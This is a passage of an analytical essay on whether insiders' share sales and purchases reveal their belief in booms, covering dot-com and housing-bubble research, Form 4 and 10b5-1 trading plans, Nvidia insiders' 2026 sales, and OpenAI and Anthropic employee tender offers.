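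To choose between the explanations, Schultz and Zaman examined the actions of managers, the venture capitalists who had funded the companies, and the underwriters who sold the shares to the public. They found many alliances and acquisitions, which they considered strong evidence of a race for market share, but only weak evidence that insiders were trying to unload overpriced stock. Insiders could still have had private doubts, because paying for acquisitions with a company's own shares is also a way to make use of a high share price. But most of them seem to have acted like people who took the internet's promise seriously, and they had the same fear of being left behind that AI executives now give as a reason to build data centers.

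Insiders sold heavily in 2000 as the lock-ups on their shares expired. *DotCom Mania*, a study of internet share prices, argued that optimists had kept prices high because betting against the shares was difficult and expensive. On this view, sales by insiders who were newly free to sell helped end the boom. Schultz (2006), in *Downward Sloping Demand Curves, the Supply of Shares*, disputed this. Internet stocks lost 58% of their value, almost $700 billion, during five weeks in March and April 2000, and they collapsed whether or not their lock-ups had expired. The timing of the sales is also poor evidence that insiders foresaw the crash, because those who sold as soon as their lock-ups expired did not choose the date.

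George Shaheen left his job running Andersen Consulting, the largest consulting firm in the world, to lead the online grocer Webvan for a package heavy in stock options. He left Webvan early in 2001, shortly before it went bankrupt. *Mass Hysteria*, a book chapter on Safari Books Online, uses his case to argue that the dot-com bubble was a collective delusion and not a fraud. Shaheen would have lost no money on the options if the shares fell, but he had given up a well-paid job to get them, so he presumably thought Webvan had a good chance.

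### Mortgage managers and their own homes

The housing bubble of the 2000s allowed a cleaner test, because the insiders' own homes were at stake. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) asked whether the people who turned mortgages into securities had known that house prices were about to crash. They sampled names from the attendance list of the industry's largest conference in 2006. Most of the people sampled were vice presidents, senior vice presidents and managing directors, senior enough to understand the market but below the top executives. The researchers then used public records to trace the homes these managers had bought and sold.

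Home purchases are good evidence of what bankers believed about housing. A home is a large part of most people's wealth, even on a banker's pay, and an employer has little reason to care whether a trader buys a second one. A manager who praised mortgage securities at work only because his bonus depended on them could still have kept his own money out of housing.

Cheng and colleagues compared the managers with stock analysts who did not cover homebuilders and with lawyers who did not specialize in real estate. The managers had received large bonuses during the boom, and anyone with a large bonus might buy a house. The analysts were a useful comparison because they worked at similar firms and probably had similar windfalls, but had no special knowledge of mortgages.

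Managers who foresaw the crash should have sold homes or moved to cheaper ones between 2004 and 2006. Those who suspected a bubble but could not predict when it would burst should at least have avoided buying more property. The researchers focused on second homes and moves to more expensive houses, because people often buy a first home when they start a family, whatever they think of prices.

On average the managers increased their exposure to housing during the boom, mainly by buying second homes and trading up, and they did not sell in time. Their homes performed significantly worse as investments than those of the comparison groups. The difference in buying between the managers and the comparison groups was greater in Southern California, where the bubble was larger, than around New York. House prices in Los Angeles rose by more than 170% between 2000 and their 2006 peak, then fell by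 over 40%. Managers at firms whose shares did badly in the crisis also did particularly badly with their own homes, so the firms that made the worst bets seem to have employed people who believed in those bets.

The managers may instead have bought expensive houses because they enjoyed them and could afford them. Cheng and colleagues checked the incomes buyers had stated on mortgage applications and found little sign that the managers had bought more cautiously for their income than the others, though these data were noisy. In 2007–2009, the managers were also quicker than either comparison group to sell homes they had bought during the boom, which suggests they had expected their high incomes to last.

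The study has limits. The managers were not subprime borrowers, the people with poor credit whose loans failed first, so their own housing decisions reveal little about what they thought of those loans. Lawsuits later uncovered emails in which some people in the business called mortgage securities garbage. But a trader could think one security was garbage and still expect house prices to keep rising, much as an AI engineer could think her employer's latest product was poor and still expect rapid progress. Cheng and colleagues also could not see the managers' other investments, and some managers may have bet against housing through those. Finally, an average can hide a minority who saw the crash coming.

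A preliminary 2012 draft by Cheng and colleagues reported that real estate lawyers had done better with their homes than the securitization managers. The lawyers knew property well but did not work in the business that was feeding the boom. Their results give some reason to think that people could have identified the bubble from the information available.

### The dispute over bank executives

Studies of bank executives appear to contradict each other. *The Wages of Failure* (Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann, 2010) found that the top five executives at Bear Stearns and at Lehman Brothers came out ahead between 2000 and 2008, even though their remaining shares became almost worthless when the banks failed in 2008. The Bear Stearns group had received about $1.4 billion from cash bonuses and share sales, and the Lehman group about $1 billion. Each group had received more than its shares were worth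 at the start of the period. Most commentators had assumed that the executives lost their fortunes, which suggested that they had made an honest mistake, since nobody knowingly ruins himself.

Bebchuk and colleagues argued that executives may take risks that are bad for the bank if they can keep the rewards for good years even when the results later reverse. The executives' losses in 2008 do not disprove this. The researchers did not conclude that the executives had expected their banks to fail.

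Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2009), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, studied chief executives at a wider group of banks. They found that the executives had not reduced their shareholdings before or during the crisis, and found no evidence of hedging. As a result, the executives suffered extremely large losses. Banks whose chief executives' interests were more closely aligned with shareholders' did no better than other banks, and on some measures did worse. *Bank Executive Compensation And Capital Requirements Reform*, a later paper in the dispute, quotes their conclusion that the chief executives' incentives could not be blamed for the crisis.

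Both sets of findings can be true because they measure different things. Suppose a banker owns $100 million of shares in 2000. Over the next eight years he receives more shares as pay, sells $200 million of them, and still holds $500 million worth when the bank collapses. He is $100 million better off than if he had sold everything in 2000 and kept the cash. He has also lost $500 million that he could have saved by selling a year earlier.

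The $500 million is better evidence of what he believed, because a banker who expected a collapse would have sold much more. The $200 million weakens that evidence somewhat, since it made him rich whatever happened and so made it easier to gamble with the rest. He may also have kept shares he doubted for fear of starting a panic. Banks depend on lenders' confidence, which they might lose if a chief executive suddenly sold most of his stake. A founder whose AI company needs to raise money every year faces a milder version of the same problem.

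### When keeping shares is a sign of overconfidence

The bankers' losses suggest that a large personal stake does not ensure good judgment. Malmendier and Tate's *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment* (2005) treats the failure to sell as a symptom of bad judgment. They studied the personal portfolios of chief executives at Forbes 500 companies. As Hall and Murphy's model showed, an executive with much of his wealth in one company should often exercise his options early to reduce his risk. Malmendier and Tate classed an executive as overconfident if he persistently did the opposite. According to Stanford GSB's *Executive Hubris Distorts Investment Decisions*, they looked for executives who regularly bought more of the company's stock or held options long after it made sense to exercise them.

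They then asked whether these executives also ran their companies differently. An overconfident executive overestimates what his company's projects will earn, so he spends too much when it has plenty of cash. He also thinks that investors undervalue the company, so he cuts back when he would have to raise outside money by selling shares at a price he considers too low. If this is right, his company's investment should rise and fall with its cash flow more than at other companies. Malmendier and Tate found this pattern, most clearly at companies that depended on selling shares to finance their investment.

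An executive who keeps his options because he knows good news is coming would look overconfident by this measure. Persistence makes that explanation less likely, because he would need good private news year after year. A companion paper by Malmendier and Tate, *Does Overconfidence Affect Corporate Investment?*, added a second measure based on how the press portrayed chief executives.

Their work complicates any comparison between insiders' holdings and capital spending. If an AI executive keeps all his shares and also approves an enormous data center, both decisions are evidence that he believes in AI. But if the same temperament led him to make both, the second adds little to the evidence that he is right. He must also expect high returns to keep so much of his wealth in one company, and that expectation may reflect his optimism more than the company's prospects.

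Overconfidence of this kind best explains AI spending when an executive can pay for data centers from his company's existing profits. It explains the spending less well when the company eagerly sells new shares to pay for them, because an overconfident executive should think the shares are underpriced.

An observer who knows that an insider is sincere still has to judge how likely the insider is to be right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of AI executives would sincerely expect today's spending to pay off if it were going to, and that 70% would expect the same even if it were not, because AI companies attract and promote enthusiasts. An observer who gave the spending a 50% chance of paying off, and then learned for certain that one of these executives sincerely expects it to, should raise that estimate to only about 53%.

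How much an observer should learn from an insider's financial choices depends on how accurate the insider's beliefs are. Corporate insiders' stock purchases suggest that they often know what will happen at their own companies over the next few months. Mortgage managers knew their business at least as well, but that did not help them predict what would happen to the market it depended on. A researcher who has worked with an unreleased AI model probably knows something about what next year's products will be able to do. But like the mortgage managers, she may have no advantage in predicting whether the industry will earn back what it has spent on data centers.

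## Share sales by executives and directors of listed AI companies

US law requires directors, officers and anyone who holds more than 10% of a class of a listed company's shares to report their trades on Form 4, in most cases within two business days. The rule covers senior people at Nvidia, which dominates the market for AI chips, and at Palantir, Meta, Oracle, Broadcom and CoreWeave. Anyone can read the forms for free. News stories about them often lead with the total dollar value, so readers can mistake a sale made to pay tax for a sign that the seller has lost confidence in the company.

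### How to read a Form 4

A Form 4 gives the date, number of shares, price and letter code of each transaction, and how many shares the insider has left. The table lists the most useful codes, as defined in the *Updated Investor Bulletin* from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, and adds a rough guide to their value as evidence of belief.

| Code | Transaction | Value as evidence |
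|---|---|---|
| P | The insider bought shares on an exchange or from another person | Usually the highest |
| S | The insider sold shares on an exchange or to another person | Depends on the size, the reason and who chose the date |
| K | The insider made an equity swap or similar hedge | Potentially high, since a hedge cuts the risk without a sale |
| M | The insider exercised an option or converted a similar award | Low, unless it was unusually early |
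| G | The insider gave shares away | Low |
| F | The insider paid an exercise price or a tax bill with shares | Close to none |
| A | The company granted the insider shares or options | None |

Code F causes much of the confusion. Suppose 100,000 of an executive's RSUs vest when the share price is $200. She now has $20 million of taxable pay, and the company keeps 45,000 of the shares to cover the tax. Her Form 4 will list those shares under code F as a $9 million disposal, although she made no decision to sell and owns 55,000 more shares than the day before. Some companies instead sell shares on the market to raise the tax money. Those sales carry the ordinary code S, so a reader has to find the reason in a footnote.

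Nvidia probably withheld shares from five executives on June 17, 2026, to cover their taxes. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Nvidia Just Doubled Its Sales*, reported that Jensen Huang, the chief executive, disposed of 45,723 shares and that four other executives disposed of between 35,000 and 41,000 each. Fitzgerald presented these as sales, probably under trading plans. But all five executives got exactly $207.41 a share, which looks more like tax withholding, because a company values all the shares it withholds on one day at the same price. Brokers who sell on the market get many prices. When Nvidia's general counsel sold 30,000 shares in November, the sale took 12 lots at prices from $145.74 to $158.06, according to Ehsan (2026), in *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Sold $4.5 Million of Nvidia Stock*. If the June disposals, worth $40 million, did pay tax, they are not evidence of what the executives think about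 AI.

The size of a sale is also easy to misjudge, because wealthy insiders often spread their shares across several accounts and trusts. Mark Stevens, an Nvidia director, sold 297,797 shares on September 12, 2025. The stock-data website MarketBeat described this as a 3.7% cut in his position, but that figure covered only one trust. A week later, GuruFocus' *NVDA* added up his accounts and found that he still had about 35 million shares, so he had sold about 0.8% of his holding.

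Totals for a whole company have the same problems and can hide how few people made a real choice. Stevens sold $407 million of stock in June 2026. Adding the five executives' disposals brings the month's total for six Nvidia insiders to $447 million, but 91% of that came from Stevens and the rest was probably for tax. Totals also need a baseline. In the decades that Lakonishok and Lee studied, managers sold nearly five times as much stock as they bought in an average year, so heavy net selling is normal.

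Since April 2023, insiders filing Form 4 have had to tick a box if a trade took place under a 10b5-1 plan, and give the date they adopted the plan (SEC, 2022). If the box is empty, the insider probably decided recently when to sell, though a tax bill or a divorce may still have forced the sale.

### How trading plans work, and how insiders gamed them

Senior executives often know something that other investors don't. In 2000 the SEC ruled that a trade counts as insider trading if the person is aware of important nonpublic information when making it, whether or not that information prompted the trade. This rule alone would have left some executives with few days when they could safely sell, so the SEC also created a defense for trades that an insider had planned before learning the information. Its *Insider Trading Arrangements and Related Disclosures* (2022) sets out the conditions. The plan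 must fix the amounts, prices and dates in advance, give a formula for them, or leave the decisions to someone who does not have the information. The insider may not change the trades later or hedge against them. According to a survey the SEC cites, insiders at 51% of S&P 500 companies used such plans in 2015.

The original rule had two large gaps. It set no waiting period, so an executive could sign a plan and sell the same day. It also allowed him to cancel the plan at any time. Suppose a plan sells 10,000 shares a month, and the executive learns that the next results will be excellent. He can cancel the plan and sell later at a better price. Canceling does not break insider-trading law, which applies to people who buy or sell. If he learns that the results will be poor, he can let the plan run. He arranged those sales in advance, but he has used inside information to decide whether they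 go ahead. An executive with several overlapping plans at different prices could profit more by canceling all but the best one.

In *SEC Rule 10b5-1 and Insiders' Strategic Trade* (2009), Alan Jagolinzer found that insiders tended to adopt trading plans before bad news, which came 72 days later on average, and to end selling plans before their company's shares did well, according to the SEC's summary.

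Larcker, Lynch and colleagues (2021), in *Gaming the System*, examined a much larger set of plans, with 20,595 plans and $105.3 billion of sales by 10,123 executives between January 2016 and May 2020, according to Vega Economics (2021), a consultancy that works with one of the researchers. They identified three warning signs: a short gap between signing and selling, a plan that covers only one trade, and a plan that starts selling before the current quarter's results come out. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that 38% of plans made a trade before that quarter's results. Sales within 30 days of signing were about 50% larger than sales six or more months after signing. When executives sold soon after signing, or before the results, the shares tended to fall considerably over the next six months.

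These patterns across thousands of plans do not prove that any one executive cheated. The law firm Davis Polk pointed out that the SEC's enforcement work had never uncovered widespread abuse, but that is limited reassurance because outsiders can't easily establish what an executive knew on the day he signed his plan.

The SEC's 2022 amendments closed most of the first gap. Directors and officers must now wait 90 days after signing a plan before the first trade, or until two business days after the company reports its results for the quarter, whichever is later, up to a maximum of 120 days. Other employees wait 30 days, according to NASPP, an association for people who run company stock plans. Directors and officers must also certify when they sign that they have no important inside information. Insiders can no longer run overlapping plans, except to sell shares to cover tax on share awards,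 and can use a single-trade plan only once a year.

An insider can still cancel a plan, but any replacement starts a new waiting period. Companies must also publicly disclose each quarter which directors and officers have adopted or ended plans.

A sale under a prearranged plan can reveal as much about an insider's long-term views as any other sale, though many news stories treat it as meaningless. The waiting period stops an executive from selling just before a poor quarter, but it hardly hinders one who thinks AI spending will collapse within two years, because he can sign a plan today and still sell in time. The sale reflects what he thought on the day he signed. A plan also makes doubt easier to hide, because an executive who has lost faith can arrange to sell most of his stake, wait three months, and truthfully describe every sale as prearranged. The best check is how much of his holding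 the plan covers.

### Nvidia's November

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, sold 6 million shares for more than $700 million between June and September 2024. He sold them under a trading plan adopted that March, so the dates of the sales are weak evidence of what he believed about AI at the time. The sales were also a small fraction of his holdings, and he kept most of his wealth in Nvidia stock.

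On November 23 the board voted unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*, Fortune). The board said senior US officials had given it confidence that he posed no risk to national security. President Trump, who had called for the reinstatement, took credit for it (Huamani and Madhani, 2026, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*, Associated Press). Congressional investigations and the company's own are continuing.

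The shares rose 31% that day, adding roughly $950 billion to Nvidia's market value. Investors had learned who would run the company, but nothing new about what AI could do or the demand for chips. In August Nvidia had reported quarterly revenue of $96.2 billion, more than double the figure a year earlier. An outside investor who sold in September and bought back on November 20 would have done very well, but he would have needed to foresee a scandal, and a correct forecast of AI progress would not have helped him.

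### The director who sold $947 million of shares

Stevens sold about 4.2 million Nvidia shares for about $947 million between August 31 and September 18, 2026, without using a trading plan. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia board director cashed out $1 billion in stock* reported the sales on November 15, three days after Huang resigned, and raised the question of whether Stevens had known something that others didn't. There is no public evidence that he did. The allegations became public in early November, about seven weeks after his last sale.

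His earlier sales give context for these. The 2024 figures come from PortfolioSavvy's *Mark A. Stevens* (2024), a copy of his Form 4, and the others come from the sources already named and a second MarketBeat report. The 2026 percentages are estimates, calculated by subtracting the later sales in the table from the 35 million shares he held in September 2025. The true percentages are somewhat higher because the estimates leave out his smaller sales in December 2025 and March 2026 and the shares he gave away.

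| Date of sales | Shares sold | Proceeds | Share of his total holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 24, 2024 | 165,000 | $20 million | 0.4% |
| September 11–19, 2025 | 848,000 | $150 million | 2.4% |
| June 2–18, 2026 | 1.9 million | $407 million | about 5% |
| August 31–September 18, 2026 | 4.2 million | $947 million | about 13% |

The timing looks much less remarkable given how often Stevens sold. Counting the two smaller sales, he sold in September, December, March, June and the following September. If the scandal had broken in any other month of that year, it would still have come within about three months of one of his sales. The start date also has an ordinary explanation, because Nvidia reported its results on August 26 and companies commonly let insiders trade in the weeks after results, when they are least likely to know something the market doesn't.

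The same explanation probably applies to a coincidence from the year before. Persis Drell, another Nvidia director, sold 40,000 shares on September 19, 2025, the same day as one of Stevens's sales. PortfolioSavvy's *Persis S. Drell* (2025) shows that she received $7.1 million, about a ninth of what Stevens received that day, but sold 22% of the shares in the trust concerned. By that measure, hers was the bigger sale. The two directors may have sold on the same day because of the calendar rather than a shared worry.

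Stevens also kept far more shares than he sold, perhaps 28 million after September 18, worth about $6 billion. By November 24, after Huang's return, his sales had saved him roughly $300 million, while the shares he kept had lost about $1.8 billion. If he had known that a crash was coming, he would have had a strong reason to sell more, although fear of prosecution might have held him back.

The growth in his sales is harder to dismiss. He sold about a sixth of his holding between June and September 2026, after selling only a few percent in the year before. Cohen and colleagues' method would class him as a routine trader from 2027 because he has sold in September three years in a row. The method uses only the month of each sale, so it does not account for the size of his latest round, which was 25 times as large as the one in September 2024.

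The rising share price explains part of the increase. Stevens sold at $121 a share in September 2024 and at about $225 two years later. An investor who wants to keep a steady fraction of his wealth in one stock has to sell as it rises. Even after these sales, Stevens had more money in Nvidia than in September 2024, when his 38.6 million shares were worth $4.7 billion. He may also have thought $225 was a generous price. His sales are modest evidence about what he thought Nvidia's shares were worth, and very weak evidence about whether he expected AI to keep improving.

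### The lawyer who sold the day before a 14% fall

Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, sold 30,000 shares for $4.54 million on November 19, 2026. The share price fell 14% the next day. A company's top lawyer is often among the first to hear of legal trouble. *SEC examines Nvidia accounting as shares log longest slide since 2008* (Dina, 2026) reported the fall alongside news that the SEC was examining Nvidia's accounts. Ehsan wrote that no specific cause for the fall had emerged.

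Teter made the November sale under a 10b5-1 plan that he had adopted on May 22, six months earlier. He had also sold 30,460 shares under the plan on September 21. That was 122 days after he adopted it, longer than the maximum waiting period the SEC requires. Ehsan concluded that the November sale gives no basis for claiming that Teter had inside information.

The amounts involved support the same conclusion. If the shares sold under the plan had gone at Friday's closing price, Teter would have received about $3.77 million, so the lucky date gained him less than $800,000. He and his family trust still had 2.9 million shares, which lost about $60 million in value on the same day. By the following Tuesday the price had recovered to $155.38, and the 30,000 shares would have sold for slightly more than he received.

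Teter's plan isn't much evidence of his long-term view either. Each sale was about 1% of his holding. If the 35,742 shares he disposed of in June went to pay tax, and tax took about half of what vested, he kept about as many new shares, so his total stake may hardly be shrinking.

Coincidences like this will keep happening, because many executives at AI companies sell shares every month or two under trading plans, and AI shares are volatile. Some sales will come just before a crash. Others will come just before a jump in price, but those rarely make the news.

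### Why nobody bought the fall

Insiders' purchases have predicted returns better than their sales have, so it may seem significant that Nvidia's insiders did not rush to buy when the price dropped. Ehsan noted on November 25 that none had made a discretionary purchase. No insider except Teter had filed a Form 4 since November 6. At their lowest, the shares cost 44% less than the average price at which Stevens had sold in September.

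Two legal obstacles explain most of the insiders' failure to buy. First, anyone who knew how the board's discussions about Huang were going had important inside information and could not lawfully trade. The lowest closing price also lasted only from Friday to Monday, when the board announced its decision. Second, insiders must give the company any profit from buying and selling its shares within six months, even if the sale comes first. If Stevens had bought shares at $125.53 on November 20, he would have owed Nvidia about $94 for each one that could be matched with a share he sold at $220 on September 18. Executives who had only given up shares to cover tax generally did not face this second obstacle, so their failure to buy means slightly more. But they were also among the people most likely to know what the board was planning.

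## Tender offers at OpenAI and Anthropic

Much less is known about share sales at OpenAI and Anthropic than at Nvidia, because employees of private companies don't file Form 4. Most of the evidence comes from tender offers. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) reports that staff at the two companies had cashed out about $14 billion of shares by June 2026. Reporters usually get the totals from unnamed people close to the deals and rarely learn what individual employees chose to do.

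A tender offer is not in itself a sign that a company's staff want to get out. Elon Musk's SpaceX held two a year for at least two years while it was private, according to Mascarenhas's *OpenAI Employees Have Cashed Out $3 Billion in Shares*. Augment's *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender* (2026) lists others from early 2026, including one at Decagon, a startup less than three years old.

### How a tender offer works

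*Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees* (Goldman, 2024) made public the terms of OpenAI's December 2024 offer, which show how these sales usually work.

Before employees decide whether to sell, the company and the buyer agree on a price, often the one from the latest funding round. In this case the buyer was SoftBank, a Japanese investment group. It offered $210 a share, in line with the $157 billion valuation investors had given the company two months earlier. Employees can sell at that price or keep their shares, but they can't negotiate.

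The company also decides who may sell. OpenAI limited the offer to people who had received their restricted stock units more than two years earlier. About 400 current and former employees qualified, when OpenAI had more than 2,000 staff. Each could sell up to $10 million of vested stock and had until December 24 to decide how much, if any, to sell. US rules require a tender offer to stay open for at least 20 business days, so staff normally have about a month to decide.

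If sellers offer more shares than the buyer has agreed to take, the company rations the sales. OpenAI put the eligible stock at $2 billion, but SoftBank would buy only $1.6 billion, so no more than 80% could have been sold even if all 400 people had tried to sell everything they were allowed to. Current employees had priority and could each sell up to the $10 million cap, while former employees were guaranteed only $2 million each.

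A seller pays tax on the gain and gives up any later returns on the shares. People who sold to SoftBank missed large gains. OpenAI's valuation more than tripled over the next ten months, although the share price rose somewhat less because the company had issued new shares.

### OpenAI's earlier sales

Clark's *Thrive Capital to Lead Purchase of OpenAI Employee Shares* reports that in 2023 the investment firm Thrive Capital led a purchase of employees' shares at a valuation of at least $80 billion. OpenAI's rules at the time made it harder for former employees to take part and penalized those who had joined competitors. The company told staff in June 2024 that it would treat current and former employees equally, but Goldman reports that current staff still had priority that December. Low sales by former employees before 2024 are therefore poor evidence that they wanted to keep their shares.

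By early 2025, current and former OpenAI employees had sold nearly $3 billion of shares since 2021, Mascarenhas reported. That summer SoftBank bought another $1 billion from employees at a valuation of $300 billion. Clark (2025) reported in *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors* that other investors were already discussing a purchase at $500 billion while that deal was closing. The SoftBank negotiations had started earlier, and the price was out of date by the time the deal closed. Employees who sold at $300 billion therefore did not necessarily value the company less than those who sold at $500 billion a few weeks later.

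Letting former employees sell also makes the totals harder to interpret. Goldman pointed out that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who left OpenAI to found Anthropic, seemed to qualify for the December 2024 sale. Anthropic would not comment on whether any of its employees took part. If one of Anthropic's founders had sold OpenAI shares, the sale would have suggested at most doubt about OpenAI, not about AI in general.

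### The $6.6 billion sale of October 2025

OpenAI first planned for staff to sell about $6 billion of shares at the $500 billion valuation. In early September it raised the ceiling to $10.3 billion and gave people who had held shares for more than two years until the end of the month to decide, according to a CNBC report carried in Newsio's *OpenAI boosts size of secondary share sale to $10.3 billion* (2025). Eligible holders sold $6.6 billion of shares. *OpenAI valuation reaches $500 billion, topping Musk's SpaceX* (Ghaffary, 2025) lists the buyers as Thrive, SoftBank, Dragoneer, T. Rowe Price and MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund. OpenAI's investors were not allowed to sell.

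Take-up, the value of shares sold as a percentage of what could have been sold, was 64% measured against the final ceiling. A person familiar with the sale told Ghaffary that the shortfall could mean staff were confident in the company's long-term viability. Newsio's *OpenAI wraps $6.6 billion share sale at $500 billion valuation* (2025) describes this as the view inside OpenAI. People at OpenAI had good reason to prefer that explanation and risked nothing by offering it.

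The ceiling is a poor basis for judging what staff believed, because OpenAI chose it and then changed it. If the company had kept its original $6 billion target, the $6.6 billion of shares that employees wanted to sell would have exceeded it by 10%, and newspapers might have reported a rush to sell.

Take-up would be more informative as a share of what eligible people were personally allowed to sell. The $10.3 billion may have been the sum of those allowances or the amount investors were willing to buy. The two can differ, as they did in December 2024. If the allowances came to only $7 billion, staff would have sold 94% of what they could, and the unused $3.7 billion would not be evidence of how confident they were. If the allowances came to $15 billion, staff would have sold 44%.

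Even if employees did sell 64% of the shares they were allowed to, that would be little sign of confidence in OpenAI. Elm Wealth's hypothetical client had a neutral view of the company and did best by selling about 70% of his shares, even though he would get a large tax break by waiting. But that 70% was a share of his whole holding, and many OpenAI employees were allowed to sell only part of theirs.

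The number of sellers also suggests that selling was normal. More than 600 people sold, but only about 400 had been eligible ten months earlier under a similar two-year rule. Unless the eligible group had at least tripled in that time, more than half of it sold something.

### What a cap hides

OpenAI let each person sell up to $30 million in the October sale, three times the earlier limit. About 75 people sold the maximum, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*. Together they sold about $2.25 billion, or 34% of the total, though they made up at most an eighth of the sellers. The other 525 or so sold $4.35 billion, an average of about $8.3 million.

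Nobody can tell how much those 75 people wanted to sell. One may have owned $35 million of shares and wanted to sell them all, while another may have owned $1 billion and wanted money for a house. The first would have sold 86% of her shares and the second 3%, but both would appear in the records as $30 million sales. Statisticians call such data censored because they show only that each person wanted to sell at least $30 million.

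The cap matters most for the people at the top. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told a court that he owns shares worth roughly $30 billion. The most he could have sold in a tender offer is about a thousandth of that. Sam Altman has said he owns no OpenAI shares, according to Moneywise's *600 OpenAI employees scored $6.6 billion in a single day*, so these sales provide no evidence about him.

The Decoder reports that investors asked for the higher cap, while Moneywise reports that the old limit had frustrated top researchers. Both may be right, and Moneywise's account implies that some of the people closest to the technology had wanted to sell more than $10 million each. Under the old cap, the 75 largest sellers could have sold at most $750 million in total, so the higher cap added at least $1.5 billion to the sale. Differences between the October 2025 total and earlier ones therefore partly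 reflect the new cap.

Sales below the cap are more informative, provided the seller had more shares to offer. Someone with $20 million of eligible stock who sold $5 million freely chose to keep the rest, unless $5 million was the most she was allowed to sell. The published figures do not show which sellers had reached their limit.

The two-year rule also limits what we can infer from the October sale. Most of the people eligible had joined OpenAI by the autumn of 2023, and for many it was the first chance to sell since ChatGPT came out in late 2022. They had made enormous gains, and some probably had nearly all their wealth in one company, which is reason enough to sell some shares. Newer employees, who had been paid in shares at much higher valuations and had less to protect, could not take part.

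### OpenAI as the buyer

OpenAI held its next large sale in August 2026 and bought the shares itself, spending about $7 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. The Decoder gives the same valuation for an earlier funding round in which OpenAI raised $122 billion.

In October 2025 outside investors bought shares at the price offered to staff, so that price was at least a rough measure of what the shares were worth. In August 2026 the company used an existing valuation, and no outsider had to pay it. Employees who sold then may have thought that the shares were worth less than the $852 billion valuation implied, or that outsiders would no longer pay that much.

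When a company buys shares from some of its owners, the remaining owners bear part of the cost. If OpenAI had been worth $600 billion, the shares it bought for $7 billion would have been worth $4.9 billion, and the sellers would have gained $2.1 billion at the expense of everyone who kept their shares. Directors who thought the price was far too high would have had a reason to refuse, but they might have accepted a loss of only about 0.35% of the company's value to keep valued staff. The purchase is therefore only weak evidence that OpenAI's directors thought the price was fair. They were also spending the company's money rather than their own, which is the main weakness of capital spending as evidence too.

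The table compares the recent offers by the value of the shares sold as a percentage of the company's total value, a measure that does not depend on the ceiling.

| Offer | Buyer | Valuation | Sold | Share of company's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2024 | SoftBank | $157 billion | up to $1.6 billion | up to 1.0% |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Outside investors | $500 billion | $6.6 billion | 1.3% |
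| Anthropic, February–April 2026 | Outside investors | $350 billion | under $6 billion | under 1.7% |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | OpenAI | $852 billion | about $7 billion | 0.8% |

OpenAI's staff sold a smaller part of the company in August 2026 than in October 2025. They may have become more confident, but it is equally possible that OpenAI offered to buy less, or that many of those with the strongest reasons to sell had already sold.

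### Anthropic's offer in early 2026

Anthropic planned its tender offer alongside a funding round. In early February it was discussing the same valuation for both, at least $350 billion excluding the new money (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation*, 2026). By late February the offer was open to current and former employees, and Anthropic expected them to sell between $5 billion and $6 billion of shares. The funding round had by then closed at a valuation of $380 billion, including the new money (Gülen, *Anthropic offers staff $6B share sale at staggering $350B valuation*, 2026).

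The sale finished by early April and fell short of the $6 billion that investors had lined up. Some investors got all the shares they asked for, while others could spend only part of the money they had set aside, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic closes tender offer below its $6B target as employees hold shares* (2026). Both that newsletter and SightsIn Plus' *Why Anthropic Employees Are Refusing to Sell Their Shares* (2026) attribute the shortfall to optimism among staff.

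"Refusing to sell" is too strong a description of what Anthropic's staff did. If they sold $5.5 billion of shares, the total was less than investors wanted but in the middle of the range Anthropic had planned. They may have sold much less. Without knowing how much they sold, an observer can't tell whether they held back more than OpenAI's staff did.

Investors wanted to buy more shares than staff would sell at the fixed price, so the price was below the level at which the two amounts would match. Perhaps staff would have sold the full $6 billion at a valuation of $450 billion. The matching price depends on what both staff and investors thought the shares were worth, so the shortfall does not show which group was unusually optimistic.

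### How far the price moved

On May 28, less than two months after the tender offer closed, Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Anthropic (2026). This is 2.8 times the earlier $350 billion valuation, but the ratio doesn't accurately measure the rise in share price because only the later valuation includes the newly raised money.

To estimate the change in the price of a share, an observer should compare the company's value just after the February round with its value just before the May one:

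$900 billion ÷ $380 billion ≈ 2.4

The $900 billion is the May valuation minus the $65 billion of new money. The calculation leaves out any shares Anthropic issued between the two rounds and assumes staff were offered the same price per share as investors in the February round. On those assumptions, an employee who sold $1 million of shares in the tender offer gave up a paper gain of about $1.4 million.

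The gain was probably somewhat smaller in practice. Investors in funding rounds usually buy preferred shares, which are paid out before other shares if the company is sold for a low price. Employees' common shares lack that protection and are normally worth a little less.

Employees who kept their shares were right about the price, but they may not have needed any special insight into AI. Anthropic had discussed the price in early February. Its annualized revenue (its current sales rate projected over a year) then rose from $19 billion in March to more than $30 billion in April. If the valuation had risen in proportion, it would have gone from $350 billion to about $550 billion. An employee who had seen the latest sales figures could have concluded that the offer was out of date, whatever she expected from the next generation of models.

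Outsiders were also eager to buy. In May Anthropic named eight firms offering unauthorized access to its shares, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Warns Investors to Avoid Certain Secondary Markets* (2026). An employee who knew of this demand could reasonably have waited for a better price.

### Other reasons to wait

Many Anthropic employees expected the company to go public soon, which would let them sell to anyone. Anthropic filed confidentially for a listing on June 1 and sold shares to the public in November. The prospect of a listing can make waiting attractive even to an employee who thinks the company will probably disappoint. Suppose she thinks Anthropic will be worth either $700 billion or $150 billion when she can next sell. If she cares only about the average result, she should refuse an offer at $350 billion if she sees more than a 36% chance of the higher value. If she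 dislikes risk, she will need better odds.

OpenAI's staff had less reason to wait in October 2025. They had no listing to expect within months, although the company had described its tender offers as annual, so they could hope for another chance to sell. Their offer also valued the company at two thirds more than the $300 billion of its last funding round, whereas Anthropic's offer was in line with the round it accompanied. We would therefore expect OpenAI's staff to sell more even if the two workforces had the same faith in AI and in their employers.

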